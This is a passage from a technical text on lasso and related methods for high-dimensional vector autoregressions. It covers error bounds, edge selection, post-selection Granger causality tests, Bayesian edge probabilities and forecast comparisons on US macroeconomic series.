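$$\frac{s\,(2\log k+\log p)}{T} ,$$

where $s$ now counts the nonzero coefficients in all equations. The term in brackets is the logarithm of $pk^2$, the number of coefficients in the system.

For the 168 US series with four lags, this logarithm is 11.6. Doubling the number of series would raise it to 13.0, so if $s$ stayed the same, the bound on the squared error would rise by only 12%. Least squares would have twice as many coefficients to estimate in each equation.

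The earlier example was an equation with 100 uncorrelated regressors, 400 observations and three nonzero coefficients of 0.25. For that equation, the formula, which leaves out a constant, gives 3 × 9.2/400 = 0.069. The lasso's actual squared coefficient error was 0.035 at the best λ for forecasting, while that of least squares on all 100 regressors would be about 0.33.

Basu and Michailidis also checked the rate in simulated regressions with 128 to 1,024 regressors and errors correlated over time. The coefficient error grew with the number of regressors, but the curves for the different sizes lined up when they plotted the error against $T$ divided by the product of $s$ and the logarithm of the number of regressors.

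### The price of dependence

The rate is the same as for independent observations. Dependence enters through the constants, which come from the matrix

$$\mathcal A(z)=I-A_1z-\dots-A_pz^p ,$$

where $z$ is a complex number of absolute value 1. Let $\mu_{\min}$ and $\mu_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $\mathcal A(z)^*\mathcal A(z)$ over all such $z$, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. A value of $\mu_{\min}$ near zero means that the system strongly amplifies shocks at some frequency. Let $\Lambda_{\min}$ and $\Lambda_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the innovation covariance matrix Σ. The bound on the coefficient error is then proportional to $Q/\alpha$, with

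$$Q=\Lambda_{\max}\Big(1+\frac{1+\mu_{\max}}{\mu_{\min}}\Big), \qquad \alpha=\frac{\Lambda_{\min}}{2\mu_{\max}} .$$

For a single series with coefficient $a$ on its previous value, $\mu_{\min}=(1-a)^2$ and $\mu_{\max}=(1+a)^2$. The error bound is 10.5 times as large at $a=0.5$ as for a series with no dependence, and about 2,400 times as large at $a=0.95$.

This bound is much too loose for a single series. The standard error of the least squares estimate of $a$ is about $\sqrt{(1-a^2)/T}$, so it falls as the series becomes more persistent. At $a = 0.95$ it is less than a third of its value at $a = 0$. Basu and Michailidis expect that the bound can be sharpened for strongly dependent data.

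The constants do reflect the links between the series, which the eigenvalues of $A_1$ can miss. In the running example, all three eigenvalues are 0.5, and $\mu_{\max}/\mu_{\min}$ is about 46. Without those links, the eigenvalues would be the same but the ratio would be only 9. In one simulation, Basu and Michailidis drew 200 regressors from one-lag VARs whose largest eigenvalue was always 0.2, and varied only the strength of the links between the series. The lasso's errors differed considerably between these systems in small and moderate samples.

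### Compared with knowing the support

An oracle inequality compares the lasso with a forecaster who already knows the support and runs least squares on the relevant regressors alone. Kock and Callot proved that, with high probability, the sum of the lasso's absolute errors in an equation is at most

$$\frac{16\,s\,\lambda}{q\,\kappa^2} ,$$

where κ² is a restricted eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix of the regressors and $q$ is any chosen number between 0 and 1. A larger $q$ tightens the bound but lowers the probability that it holds. Their bound for the forecaster who knows the support is also $s$ times a term that shrinks at nearly the rate $1/\sqrt T$. The lasso's term has larger constants and includes logarithms of $k$ and $p$. Not knowing the support is therefore much less costly than estimating every coefficient freely.

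The inequality holds at every sample size, and the number of series can grow much faster than the number of observations, $T$. But the number of nonzero coefficients per equation must grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

However, the guarantee is of little use for samples of realistic length. For standardised data with 168 series, four lags and 195 observations, the theorem requires a λ of about 1,870, although any λ above 1 sets every coefficient to zero. The required λ would fall below 1 only with more than three trillion observations. Basu and Michailidis obtain a rate without most of the logarithmic factors, but they do not specify its constants.

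Both theorems assume normal innovations. For broken adaptive ridge, Cubadda and colleagues allow heavier tails and a variance that changes over time. They require slightly more than four finite moments, which a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom has. But the number of regressors can grow only as a power of $T$, and they assume part of the restricted eigenvalue condition for the sample instead of proving it. They also allow many small nonzero coefficients, and in that case they do not regard recovering the exact support as a natural goal.

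Unit roots are harder to handle because a series with a unit root has no fixed variance, so the covariances in these proofs do not converge to fixed values. Kock and Callot let the largest eigenvalue approach 1 as the sample grows, but in a system of fixed size and more slowly than $1-T^{-1/4}$, which is only 0.9 at 10,000 observations. They also mention work by Liao and Phillips on shrinkage in cointegrated VARs, where series with unit roots move together in the long run, but that work concerns small systems.

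### Coefficients large enough to find

The error bounds don't require the nonzero coefficients to be large. If the lasso drops a coefficient of 0.01, the squared error rises by at most 0.0001, but the estimated support is wrong. The lasso recovers the exact support only if λ is above the noise in every irrelevant regressor and every true nonzero coefficient exceeds λ by more than its own noise.

In the example with three coefficients of 0.25, the best λ for recovering the exact support is about 0.165, roughly twice the best λ for forecasting. With this larger λ, the lasso recovers the equation's exact support in about 79% of samples, but the MSFE is about 9% above the innovation variance, compared with 3.5% at the best λ for forecasting. In a system of 100 such equations with independent errors, the chance of recovering the exact support of every equation is about one in ten billion. For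 a 90% chance, every nonzero coefficient would have to be about 0.41 or larger.

Kock and Callot prove that the lasso drops no relevant regressor if the smallest nonzero coefficient exceeds their bound on the total error, $16s\lambda/(q\kappa^2)$. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. With three nonzero coefficients, uncorrelated regressors and λ = 0.165, the condition would require coefficients of at least 7.9.

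### An irrelevant series that enters first

Large coefficients and a long sample are still not enough if an irrelevant regressor is too closely correlated with the relevant ones. Suppose that series 1, 2 and 3 are pure noise with variance 1, and that series 4 follows

$$y_{4,t}=0.5\,y_{1,t-1}+0.5\,y_{2,t-1}+u_{4,t} .$$

Series 1 and 2 are uncorrelated with each other, series 3 has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, and $u_{4,t}$ is independent of all three. Series 3 has no effect on series 4, but its last value has a covariance of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 with series 4, compared with only 0.5 for the last value of series 1 or series 2.

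As λ falls from a high value, series 3 therefore enters the equation first. Even with unlimited data, the lasso keeps only series 3 for λ between 0.35 and 0.6, and all three for any smaller positive λ, so no positive λ gives the correct graph. At λ = 0.1, for example, the coefficients on series 1, 2 and 3 are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.07.

The cause is the lasso's own shrinkage. If it kept only series 1 and 2, it would shrink both coefficients by λ. The unexplained part of series 4 would then have a covariance of 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ with series 3. This is above the cut-off of λ, so series 3 would enter. In general, let $C$ be the correlation matrix of the relevant regressors and $c_j$ the column of their correlations with an irrelevant regressor $j$. In a large sample, regressor $j$ stays out if

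$$\big|\,c_j'\,C^{-1}\operatorname{sign}(\beta)\,\big|<1 ,$$

where $\operatorname{sign}(\beta)$ holds the signs of the relevant coefficients. Statisticians call this the irrepresentable condition. The signs matter. If series 2 had a coefficient of −0.5, its correlation with series 3 would offset that of series 1, and the lasso could find the right graph.

Errors in edge selection affect the forecasts much less than they affect the graph. The restricted eigenvalue condition holds in the example, so all three coefficients approach their true values as the sample grows and λ falls towards zero. The false edge remains in the graph but becomes very weak.

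The adaptive lasso can exclude series 3 by penalising it more heavily. If the first stage uses λ = 0.1, the second-stage penalty on series 3 is five times that on series 1 and 2, which is enough. Kock and Callot prove that the adaptive lasso finds the exact set of nonzero coefficients with probability approaching 1, without the irrepresentable condition. But the number of nonzero coefficients per equation must grow more slowly than $T^{1/4}$, and the smallest of them must not shrink faster than roughly $T^{-1/4}$, whereas sampling noise shrinks much faster, at the rate $T^{-1/2}$.

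The second simulation is harder, with coefficients of only 0.15 at the first lag and −0.1 at the fourth, and a largest eigenvalue of 0.98. Neither the lasso nor the adaptive lasso ever found the exact support, even with 500 observations. The adaptive lasso's second stage dropped some true coefficients that the first had kept, which made its estimates slightly less accurate than the lasso's.

### False edges after a cut-off

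A less ambitious aim is to limit the number of false edges. Basu and Michailidis set every lasso coefficient below a cut-off to zero, which is 2λ in the notation used here. If their two conditions hold, at most

$$\frac{192\,s}{\alpha}$$

false coefficients remain. The reason is that each false coefficient above the cut-off uses up at least 2λ of the total absolute error, which their theorem limits. The limit they give for that total would in fact allow a smaller constant of 64. The result needs neither large coefficients nor the irrepresentable condition, and the bound does not grow with the number of series if $s$ and α stay the same.

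The bound's numerical value is too large to be useful in most systems. With uncorrelated innovations of variance 1, α is at most 0.5, so the bound is at least 384 false coefficients for every true one. For a system of 100 series with 300 true coefficients, that is at least 115,200 false coefficients, although only 9,700 coefficients are actually zero.

Applying a cut-off can work well, but 2λ may be too strict. In the example with coefficients of 0.25, the lasso with λ = 0.079 kept about 11 false coefficients per equation. A cut-off of 2λ removed nearly all of them, but also about 40% of the true ones. A cut-off of λ left a false coefficient in only about one equation in seven and kept 97% of the true ones.

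### Correlated innovations in simulations

Basu and Michailidis compared the least squares and likelihood losses on simulated one-lag VARs in which 5% to 10% of the coefficients, at random positions, were nonzero. The innovations had variance 1 and one of three correlation patterns. In the first, half of the innovations had pairwise correlation ρ and the other half were independent. In the second, described earlier, the correlation was ρ within each half and zero between the halves. In the third, the correlation between the innovations of series $i$ and $j$ was $\rho^{|i-j|}$, which fades with distance.

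The table shows averages over 1,000 data sets, each with 30 series and 120 observations. The errors are again relative to the size of $A_1$. An edge score is the probability that a true edge ranks above an absent one. The table lists the lasso's edge score with the least squares loss first, then with the likelihood loss.

| Correlated innovations | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso | Likelihood lasso | Edge scores |
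|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half, ρ = 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| One half, ρ = 0.9 | 2.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Both halves, ρ = 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.85 |
| Both halves, ρ = 0.9 | 4.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.85 |
| Fading, ρ = 0.5 | 1.77 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.93 |
| Fading, ρ = 0.9 | 3.74 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.91 |

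In the easiest case, the lasso has a clear advantage over ridge, with an error of 0.68 against 0.80. Strong correlation removes most of this advantage in the first and third patterns and reverses it in the second. The likelihood lasso's error is no higher at ρ = 0.9 than at ρ = 0.5 in any of the three patterns.

Strongly correlated innovations also make the series correlated. A little noise can then lead the lasso to add a false edge even when the irrepresentable condition holds, just as it could lead the lasso to add a false second lag to a persistent series.

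The theory explains only part of this pattern. With ρ = 0.9, the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σ are 0.1 and 13.6 whether one half of the series is correlated or both halves are. The error bound for a given $A_1$ is therefore the same in both cases, but the lasso's actual error was 0.80 in one and 0.98 in the other.

Results were similar in a smaller design with 10 series and 30 observations. With ρ = 0.9 in both halves, the errors were 3.57 for least squares, 0.80 for ridge, 0.87 for the lasso and 0.72 for the likelihood lasso. The edge scores were 0.64 for the lasso and 0.76 for the likelihood lasso. Over both designs and all values of ρ, including 0.7, ridge had a smaller error than the ordinary lasso in 5 of 18 settings, and the likelihood lasso had a smaller error than ridge in all 18.

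Basu and Michailidis note that sparse matrices with strong coefficients suit the lasso, so its advantage over ridge is unsurprising. They give no edge scores for ridge, although one could rank edges by the size of the ridge coefficients. The simulation therefore does not show whether the lasso also ranks edges better.

### How often the whole graph is right

In their 2026 simulations, Cubadda and colleagues measured how often each method found the exact support of the whole system. The table shows their easiest design, in which each series depends only on its own last value, with a coefficient of 0.5, and the innovations are uncorrelated. Each method was fitted to 500 observations, with λ chosen by extended BIC. The adaptive lasso used ridge regression for its initial estimates.

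| Series ($k$) | Lasso | Adaptive lasso | SCAD | Broken adaptive ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 58% | 84% | 41% |
| 40 | 2% | 30% | 67% | 9% |
| 80 | 0.2% | 9% | 44% | 0.1% |
| 160 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| 320 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |

With 100 observations, no method found the exact support in more than 1% of the runs in any design, and with 50 observations none did in any run. SCAD's lead also depended on the design. With two nonzero coefficients per equation, 20 series and 500 observations, broken adaptive ridge found the exact support in 41% of the runs, SCAD in 7% and the lasso in 2%. With five or ten nonzero coefficients per equation, no method found it in any run.

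A single error anywhere in the system counts as a failure, so a failed estimate can still give a very accurate graph. With 320 series in the easiest design, SCAD and the lasso both failed by this standard but kept all 320 true coefficients. Out of more than 100,000 zeros, SCAD kept about 6 false coefficients on average and the lasso about 24.

The failures with ten nonzero coefficients per equation are more serious. With 20 series and 500 observations, the methods found only 13% to 26% of the true coefficients. The design formula implies that one coefficient in each equation is about 0.5 in absolute value, while the other nine are at most about 0.11 and typically around 0.05. Sampling noise in a single coefficient is also about 0.05 at this sample size, so most of the edges they missed were too weak for any of these methods to detect reliably.

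## Testing a single edge after selection

The lasso estimates a whole graph but gives no error rate for any edge in it. Testing whether one particular series helps to predict another requires a test with a known false-positive rate, usually 5%. Refitting the selected model by least squares and using the usual p-values does not provide such a test, because the same data were used to select the model. A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true coefficient is zero, and the usual formula for it is wrong after selection.

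### Why refitted p-values fail

In the earlier equation with 100 uncorrelated regressors and 400 observations, each least squares coefficient has a standard error of about 0.05. At λ = 0.079, the lasso kept about 11 of the 97 coefficients whose true value is zero. After refitting, about five of these 11 would have p-values below 5%. Stricter selection leaves fewer false edges, but those that remain have smaller p-values. At λ = 0.128, only about one false coefficient survives, and its refitted p-value is always below about 1% because its least squares estimate has to be more than 2.56 standard errors from zero to be selected.

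An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the edge in advance and leaving its coefficient unpenalised, so that the lasso selects only the other regressors, called controls. The test can still fail if the lasso drops a control that matters moderately. Suppose that series 1 has no effect on series 3, but series 2 does:

$$y_{3,t}=0\cdot y_{1,t-1}+0.15\,y_{2,t-1}+u_{3,t} .$$

Series 1 and 2 are pure noise with a correlation of 0.7, all variances except that of series 3 are 1, and there are 400 observations. With λ = 0.1, the lasso drops series 2 in about three quarters of samples. The refitted coefficient on series 1 then includes part of the effect of series 2. It averages 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105, about two standard errors, and the test produces a false edge in 55% of these samples. Over all samples, the false-positive rate is about 43% instead of 5%.

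More data would solve the problem for this coefficient but not in general. With 10,000 observations and λ = 0.02, the lasso would practically always keep a coefficient of 0.15, but the test would fail just as badly if the coefficient were 0.03. *Lasso Inference for High-Dimensional Time Series* (Adamek, Smeekes and Wilms, 2020) credits Leeb and Pötscher with showing that inference is invalid when it ignores the selection step. The usual theory would apply if every nonzero coefficient were large enough for the lasso to find, but an analyst can rarely assume this.

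### Selecting the controls twice

A missing control biases the tested coefficient only if it affects the target and is also correlated with the candidate cause. In *Granger Causality Testing in High-Dimensional VARs*, Hecq, Margaritella and Smeekes therefore look for controls in both places. They adapt a method that Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen developed for estimating treatment effects. To test whether series $j$ helps to forecast series $i$:

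1. Run a lasso of $y_{i,t}$ on the lags of every series except $j$.
2. For each lag $\ell$ from 1 to $p$, run a lasso of $y_{j,t-\ell}$ on the same regressors.
3. Take the union, which contains every regressor that at least one of these $p+1$ lassos kept.
4. Regress $y_{i,t}$ on the union by least squares and save the residuals.
5. Regress these residuals on the union plus all $p$ lags of series $j$, and compute $R^2$, the share of their variation that this regression explains.

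If there is no edge, $T R^2$ has approximately a chi-square distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom. With four lags, a 5% test reports an edge when $TR^2$ exceeds 9.49. For short samples, Hecq and colleagues recommend the statistic

$$F=\frac{R^2/p}{(1-R^2)/(T-\hat s-p)} ,$$

where $\hat s$ is the number of controls in the union, and compare it with an F distribution.

In the example, the lasso for series 3 keeps series 2 in about 84% of samples. The lasso for series 1 almost always keeps series 2, because the correlation between series 1 and 2 is 0.7, far above λ. The final regression therefore almost always includes series 2, and the false-positive rate returns to about 5%.

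Hecq and colleagues describe this as allowing the lasso "one free mistake". Both lassos are likely to miss a control only if its links with the target and the candidate are both weak. If a control's effect on the target and its correlation with the candidate were both 0.1, omitting it would cause a bias of 0.01, or a fifth of a standard error, and raise the false-positive rate to about 5.5%. But ten such omissions, with biases in the same direction, could add up to two standard errors. The theory therefore requires sparsity both in the target's equation and in the regressions that predict the candidate. It does not require the lasso to find exactly the right controls, or the nonzero coefficients to exceed any minimum size.

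### How well the test works

Hecq and colleagues simulated one-lag systems with 10 to 100 series. The table shows results for a non-sparse design with 100 series. Each series has a coefficient of 0.4 on its own lag and −0.16 on its neighbours' lags, and the coefficients shrink toward zero with distance but never reach it. The tested coefficient is set to zero to measure false positives and to −0.16 to measure power, the probability of finding a real edge. The table compares the post-selection test with an ordinary test that uses only the past of the two series. Both tests have a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, and BIC chooses λ.

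| Observations | False positives, double selection | False positives, two series only | Power, double selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9% | 5.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 6.7% | 35% |
| 200 | 5.5% | 8.9% | 65% |
| 500 | 4.3% | 13.9% | 97% |

As in the earlier pairwise example, a longer sample makes the two-series test worse. Hecq and colleagues mention a rate of 45% for samples as long as those in their application, but their tables stop at 500 observations. They do not report a test that selects controls only once, so their simulations do not show how much the second selection adds.

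Adding irrelevant series reduces power only slightly. In a sparse design with a tested coefficient of 0.2 and 200 observations, power was 89% with 10 series and 85% with 100. Power with 100 series fell further, to 54%, when the innovations of neighbouring series had a correlation of 0.7.

The choice of λ also affects a test differently from a graph estimate. Extended BIC keeps false edges out of a graph by selecting few coefficients, but this can omit controls that the test needs. In a third design, with 50 series in blocks of five and 200 observations, the false-positive rate was 12.4% with extended BIC and 6.9% with BIC. Hecq and colleagues recommend BIC with a lower limit on λ, so that each lasso keeps at most half as many regressors as there are observations.

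They applied the test to the daily volatility of 30 large US stocks from March 2008 to February 2017. The regressors were each stock's volatility on the previous day and its averages over the previous week and month. At the 1% level, double selection found 54 of the 870 possible edges, while tests on two stocks at a time found 803. With 2,236 days of data, least squares on all 30 stocks was also feasible. It found 44 edges, 43 of which double selection had also found.

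For 2016–17 alone, a sample of 284 days, double selection found 91 edges, two-series tests 85, and full least squares only five. Power should be lower in a shorter sample, so the rise from 54 edges for the full period to 91 suggests either that the links between stocks changed or that some of the new edges are false. The graph also changed with the controls. When Hecq and colleagues added the 435 correlations between pairs of stocks to the model for the full period, they found 113 edges, only 31 of which were among the original 54. They suggest that the correlations had been hiding some of the effects.

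These tests assume a stable VAR. *Inference in Non-stationary High-Dimensional VARs* (2023) extends double selection to non-stationary series by adding extra lags.

### Correcting the lasso estimate

Another approach keeps the lasso estimate $\hat\beta$ and adds a correction for its shrinkage. The debiased lasso, also called the desparsified lasso, is

$$\tilde\beta=\hat\beta+\frac1T\,M\sum_t x_t\,(y_{i,t}-x_t'\hat\beta) ,$$

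where $M$ approximates the inverse of the regressors' sample covariance matrix. The correction uses whatever covariance remains between the regressors and the lasso residuals. With standardised, uncorrelated regressors, $M$ is the identity matrix. A least squares value of 0.50 that the lasso shrank to 0.42 leaves a covariance of 0.08, and adding it back gives 0.50. A value of −0.04 that the lasso set to zero returns to −0.04. The corrected estimates are therefore not sparse, but each has an approximately normal distribution from which one can compute a p-value.

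If least squares has a unique solution, using the exact inverse for $M$ reproduces it. With more regressors than observations there is no inverse, so Adamek and colleagues run a lasso of each regressor on all the others. Let $z_{j,t}$ be the part of regressor $j$ that this lasso leaves unexplained. The corrected coefficient is then

$$\tilde\beta_j=\hat\beta_j+\frac{\sum_t z_{j,t}\,(y_{i,t}-x_t'\hat\beta)}{\sum_t z_{j,t}\,x_{j,t}} .$$

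In the example with series 1 and 2, a lasso with λ = 0.1 predicts series 1 from series 2 with a coefficient of 0.6 instead of 0.7, so its residual still has a covariance of 0.1 with series 2. If the main lasso drops series 2, the bias in the corrected coefficient on series 1 is about 0.15 × 0.1/0.58 = 0.026, a quarter of the bias after refitting. As with double selection, the bias is small because it is the product of two small errors.

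In a VAR, the lassos that predict one regressor from the others usually leave residuals that are correlated over time. Adamek and colleagues account for this correlation in their theory and standard errors. They also allow fat tails, changing variances and many small nonzero coefficients. *High Dimensional Granger Causality Tests* debiases estimates from a penalty that combines the lasso and group lasso, which allows joint tests of all the lags of a series.

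Deshpande, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2020), in *Online Debiasing for Adaptively Collected High-dimensional Data*, point out a further source of bias. The innovation in one period affects the regressors in later periods, and $M$ is computed from the regressors from all periods, so the noise in the correction, $\frac1T M\sum_t x_tu_{i,t}$, may not average zero. In their example with 15 series, five lags and 60 observations, the noise was visibly off-centre.

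Their remedy is to compute a separate matrix $M_t$ for each period, using only earlier information. Each term $M_tx_tu_{i,t}$ then has mean zero given the past, and the sum is approximately normal if its variance stabilizes as the sample grows. The number of nonzero coefficients must grow more slowly than $\sqrt T/\log(kp)$, which is about 2 for the 168 US series with four lags. This is again only a limit on growth, but such a small value suggests that the normal approximation may be poor in samples of this size.

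### Comparing two lasso fits

Das and Babadi (2021), in *Non-Asymptotic Guarantees for Robust Identification of Granger Causality via the LASSO*, return to Granger's original comparison of forecast errors. They fit one lasso with the lags of the candidate and another without them, using the same λ, and compute

$$\frac{\text{mean squared residual without the candidate}}{\text{mean squared residual with it}}-1 .$$

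They report an edge if this statistic exceeds a threshold. If the lasso fit that includes the candidate sets the coefficients on all its lags to zero, the two fits are identical and the statistic is exactly zero. The threshold is therefore a second screen for edges that the lasso has already kept.

Das and Babadi prove results for Granger tests on finite samples, whereas most theory for these tests describes what happens as the sample grows without limit. They show that the conditions under which the lasso estimates the coefficients well also suffice to detect an edge with high probability if its effect is strong enough. They also bound the false-positive rate for a given threshold.

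The guarantee covers only two-series systems with normal innovations, so the statistic shares the weakness of other pairwise tests. In a long sample from the running example, it would settle near 0.05 for the edge from series 1 to series 3, even though that edge does not exist.

### A posterior probability for each edge

A Bayesian analysis can give each edge a probability instead of a p-value. Heaps, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian inference of sparsity in stable vector autoregressive processes*, use a spike-and-slab prior, under which each coefficient between different series is exactly zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise comes from a normal distribution (the slab). The model estimates the share of nonzero coefficients from the data. The probability of an edge is the share of posterior draws in which at least one of its lag coefficients is nonzero.

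Their prior also rules out unstable VARs. It first generates unrestricted matrices $Z_1,\dots,Z_p$, whose companion matrix has a largest absolute eigenvalue of $r$, and a number $u$ between 0 and 1. It then sets

$$A_\ell=\Big(\frac ur\Big)^{\ell} Z_\ell .$$

The resulting VAR has a largest absolute eigenvalue of $u$, so it is always stable, and every zero coefficient stays zero. The running example with a feedback of 0.8 had a largest eigenvalue of about 1.004, so with $u$ = 0.9 the rule would multiply every coefficient by 0.896.

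Heaps and colleagues compared this method with a lasso tuned by extended BIC on 540 simulated data sets, with 5 to 20 series and 200 or 1,000 observations. They counted a coefficient as nonzero if its posterior probability of being nonzero exceeded 0.5. The stable prior made markedly fewer errors than the lasso when only 10% of the coefficients were zero, and typically fewer when 50% or 90% were.

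Heaps and colleagues also looked at coefficients whose probability of being nonzero was above 0.9 or below 0.1, a little over half of the total. With the stable prior, the error rates for these coefficients were mostly near zero. Without the stability restriction, the error rates were often no lower than for all coefficients together, especially with two or four lags, so a high probability was not a reliable sign of an edge. But they generated the true coefficients with the same formula as their prior, which favours the stable version.

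On 20 quarterly US series, the posterior probability of an edge from consumer prices to the Federal funds rate was 0.9993, and that of the reverse edge was 0.9888. These figures depend on the prior as well as the data. If the data are ten times as likely with an edge as without it, a prior probability of 50% gives a posterior probability of 91%, but a prior of 5% gives only 34%.

Posterior probabilities can also reveal a pattern across edges when few individual edges are clear. Heaps and colleagues analysed recordings from nine brain regions of a patient with epilepsy. Few directed edges had a probability above 0.5, but those from the left hemisphere to the right had markedly higher probabilities than the rest. The patient's seizures started in the left hemisphere and stopped after surgery there. The pattern appeared in only one of two frequency bands, and it could not be checked in the other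 three patients because none had recordings from both hemispheres.

The main practical limit is computation, because the algorithm updates a separate zero-or-nonzero indicator for every coefficient between different series. The 168 US series with four lags would need 112,224 indicators.

### Testing thousands of edges

A system of 100 series has 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible edges. If none exists, testing each at the 5% level gives 495 false edges on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false edge below 5% but misses many real edges.

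A compromise is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false edges among those reported. *Discovering the Network Granger Causality in Large Vector Autoregressive Models*, by Uematsu and Yamagata, does this with debiased lasso estimates. Each estimate divided by its standard error gives a test statistic. For $N$ tested coefficients and a target rate $q$, the procedure looks for the lowest cut-off $c$ at which

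$$\frac{N\cdot P(|Z|>c)}{\text{number of test statistics beyond } c}\le q ,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The numerator is the number of false findings expected if every coefficient were zero. If no cut-off up to a set limit qualifies, the procedure uses $\sqrt{2\log N}$, which is 4.29 for 9,900 tests.

Suppose 100 of the 9,900 edges are real, each with one lag, a coefficient of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.05. The table shows the expected results of three rules.

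| Rule | Cut-off | Real edges found | False edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for each edge | 1.96 | 98 | 490 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 3.34 | 75 | 8 |
| Bonferroni, 5% overall | 4.56 | 29 | 0.05 |

Uematsu and Yamagata also count a real effect as a false discovery if its estimated sign is wrong. They offer a bootstrap version for samples where the normal approximation is poor, and a more robust version that allows any dependence between the series. In their simulations, the normal and bootstrap versions controlled the false discovery rate and had high power.

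With several lags, their procedure controls the false discovery rate for coefficients, not for edges. Suppose it reports 100 coefficients, 10 of them false. If the 90 real ones belong to 30 edges with three lags each, and each false one creates a separate edge, then 10 of the 40 reported edges are false, which is 25%, compared with 10% of the coefficients. Testing all the lags of a pair jointly, as Hecq and colleagues do, would avoid this.

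Hecq and colleagues did not correct their stock volatility results for multiple testing. At the 1% level, 870 tests produce at most about nine false edges on average, which is 16% of the 54 edges that double selection found. The same calculation gives 1% of the 803 edges that the two-series tests found, but it assumes that each test has the right false-positive rate. The two-series tests don't have the right rate because they leave out the other 28 stocks.

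## Forecast accuracy against least squares and ridge

On real data, the lasso usually forecasts much better than least squares when each equation has many coefficients. Its advantage over models that forecast each series only from its own past is much smaller, and for some series it has no advantage. The evidence on ridge is mixed. Bayesian VARs with normal priors, which shrink coefficients as ridge does, forecast much less accurately than the lasso in one large comparison but forecast well in other studies.

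### What makes a comparison fair

In a fair comparison, every method uses the same series, the same maximum number of lags and the same forecast dates, and each forecast uses only earlier data. The competing methods also need careful tuning, since ridge can forecast poorly when its penalty strength is badly chosen.

A sound tuning procedure can still search too narrow a range. In an example with three monthly US series, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses validation to choose among 6, 12 and 24 lags and among λ values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for a lasso. Validation selected 24 lags and a λ of 0.1, the largest values tried, so a wider search might have found a better model. The data in this example and in the US comparisons below also include later revisions, which no forecaster had at the time.

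A univariate autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own lags only, is an essential benchmark. For series 3 in the running example, forecasting the mean gives an MSFE of 2.03, using the series' own past gives 1.26, and the full model gives 1.00. About three quarters of the full model's improvement over the mean therefore requires no other series. Comparing the VAR only with the mean would wrongly attribute the whole improvement to links between series.

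### The US quarterly contest

Nicholson and colleagues compared 16 methods on their four sets of quarterly US series, with up to four lags. They chose the penalty strengths by forecasting 1977 to 1992, and then forecast each of the 61 quarters from late 1992 to the end of 2007, always fitting the models to the most recent 134 quarters.

The table gives the one-quarter-ahead MSFE, with each series' squared errors divided by its variance over the forecast period. A forecaster who knew each series' mean over that period in advance and always predicted it would score 1. Scores are comparable only within a column, because each column averages over a different set of series.

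| Method | 10 series | 20 series | 40 series | 168 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.875 | 0.780 | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Own-other penalty | 0.889 | 0.773 | 0.731 | 0.832 |
| Elementwise penalty | 0.918 | 0.773 | 0.756 | 0.804 |
| Least squares, lags chosen by AIC | 2.645 | 15.145 | 2.281 | not possible |
| Least squares, one lag | 1.138 | 1.050 | 1.321 | not possible |
| Three Bayesian VARs | 1.034 to 1.215 | 0.965 to 1.127 | 1.052 to 1.431 | 1.587 to 1.788 |
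| Univariate autoregressions | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.860 |
| Historical mean | 1.039 | 1.066 | 1.041 | 1.053 |

With 40 series, the error of least squares with lags chosen by AIC was three times the lasso's. But the entry of 15.145 for 20 series looks odd. AIC always chose three lags there, or 60 regressors per equation, and by the textbook formula, estimating that many coefficients from about 130 quarters should less than double the squared error. The one-lag model is a safer measure of least-squares accuracy on these data. The lasso's error was 23%, 26% and 42% lower than that model's with 10, 20 and 40 series, respectively.

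Univariate autoregressions achieve most of that gain. With 40 series, replacing the one-lag least squares VAR with univariate autoregressions lowered the error by 39%, from 1.321 to 0.812, and switching from those to the lasso lowered it by another 5%. The lasso showed no gain over the univariate models with ten series, an 8% gain with 20, and a 3% gain with 168.

The univariate models were a strong benchmark because Nicholson and colleagues fitted them with a hierarchical lag penalty and gave each series its own λ, while the lasso used one λ for the whole system. Autoregressions fitted by ordinary least squares would probably have done a little worse.

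The study used a model confidence set to judge which differences could be due to chance. This procedure discards methods with significantly larger errors until the remaining methods no longer differ significantly. With ten series, the lasso, the own-other penalty, the univariate models and one factor model remained. With 20 series, only the lasso and two of the hierarchical penalties remained. The univariate models were discarded, so the gain from using other series was statistically clear. With 40 series, only the own-other penalty remained.

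Nicholson and colleagues repeated the exercise on a newer collection of 210 series that runs to the end of 2018. Again, the sparse methods and the univariate models had similar accuracy in small systems, and the own-other and elementwise penalties did best in the largest system at short horizons.

### Which series gain from the others

The gain with 168 series averages 3% but varies widely between categories of series. The table compares the lasso with the univariate models for seven of the 13 categories.

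| Category (number of series) | Lasso | Univariate | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment (7) | 0.738 | 0.978 | −25% |
| Money and credit (8) | 0.875 | 0.987 | −11% |
| Employment (20) | 0.629 | 0.665 | −5% |
| Interest rates (14) | 0.752 | 0.791 | −5% |
| Prices (52) | 0.922 | 0.932 | −1% |
| Exchange rates (5) | 1.053 | 1.008 | +4% |
| Stock prices (5) | 1.291 | 1.003 | +29% |

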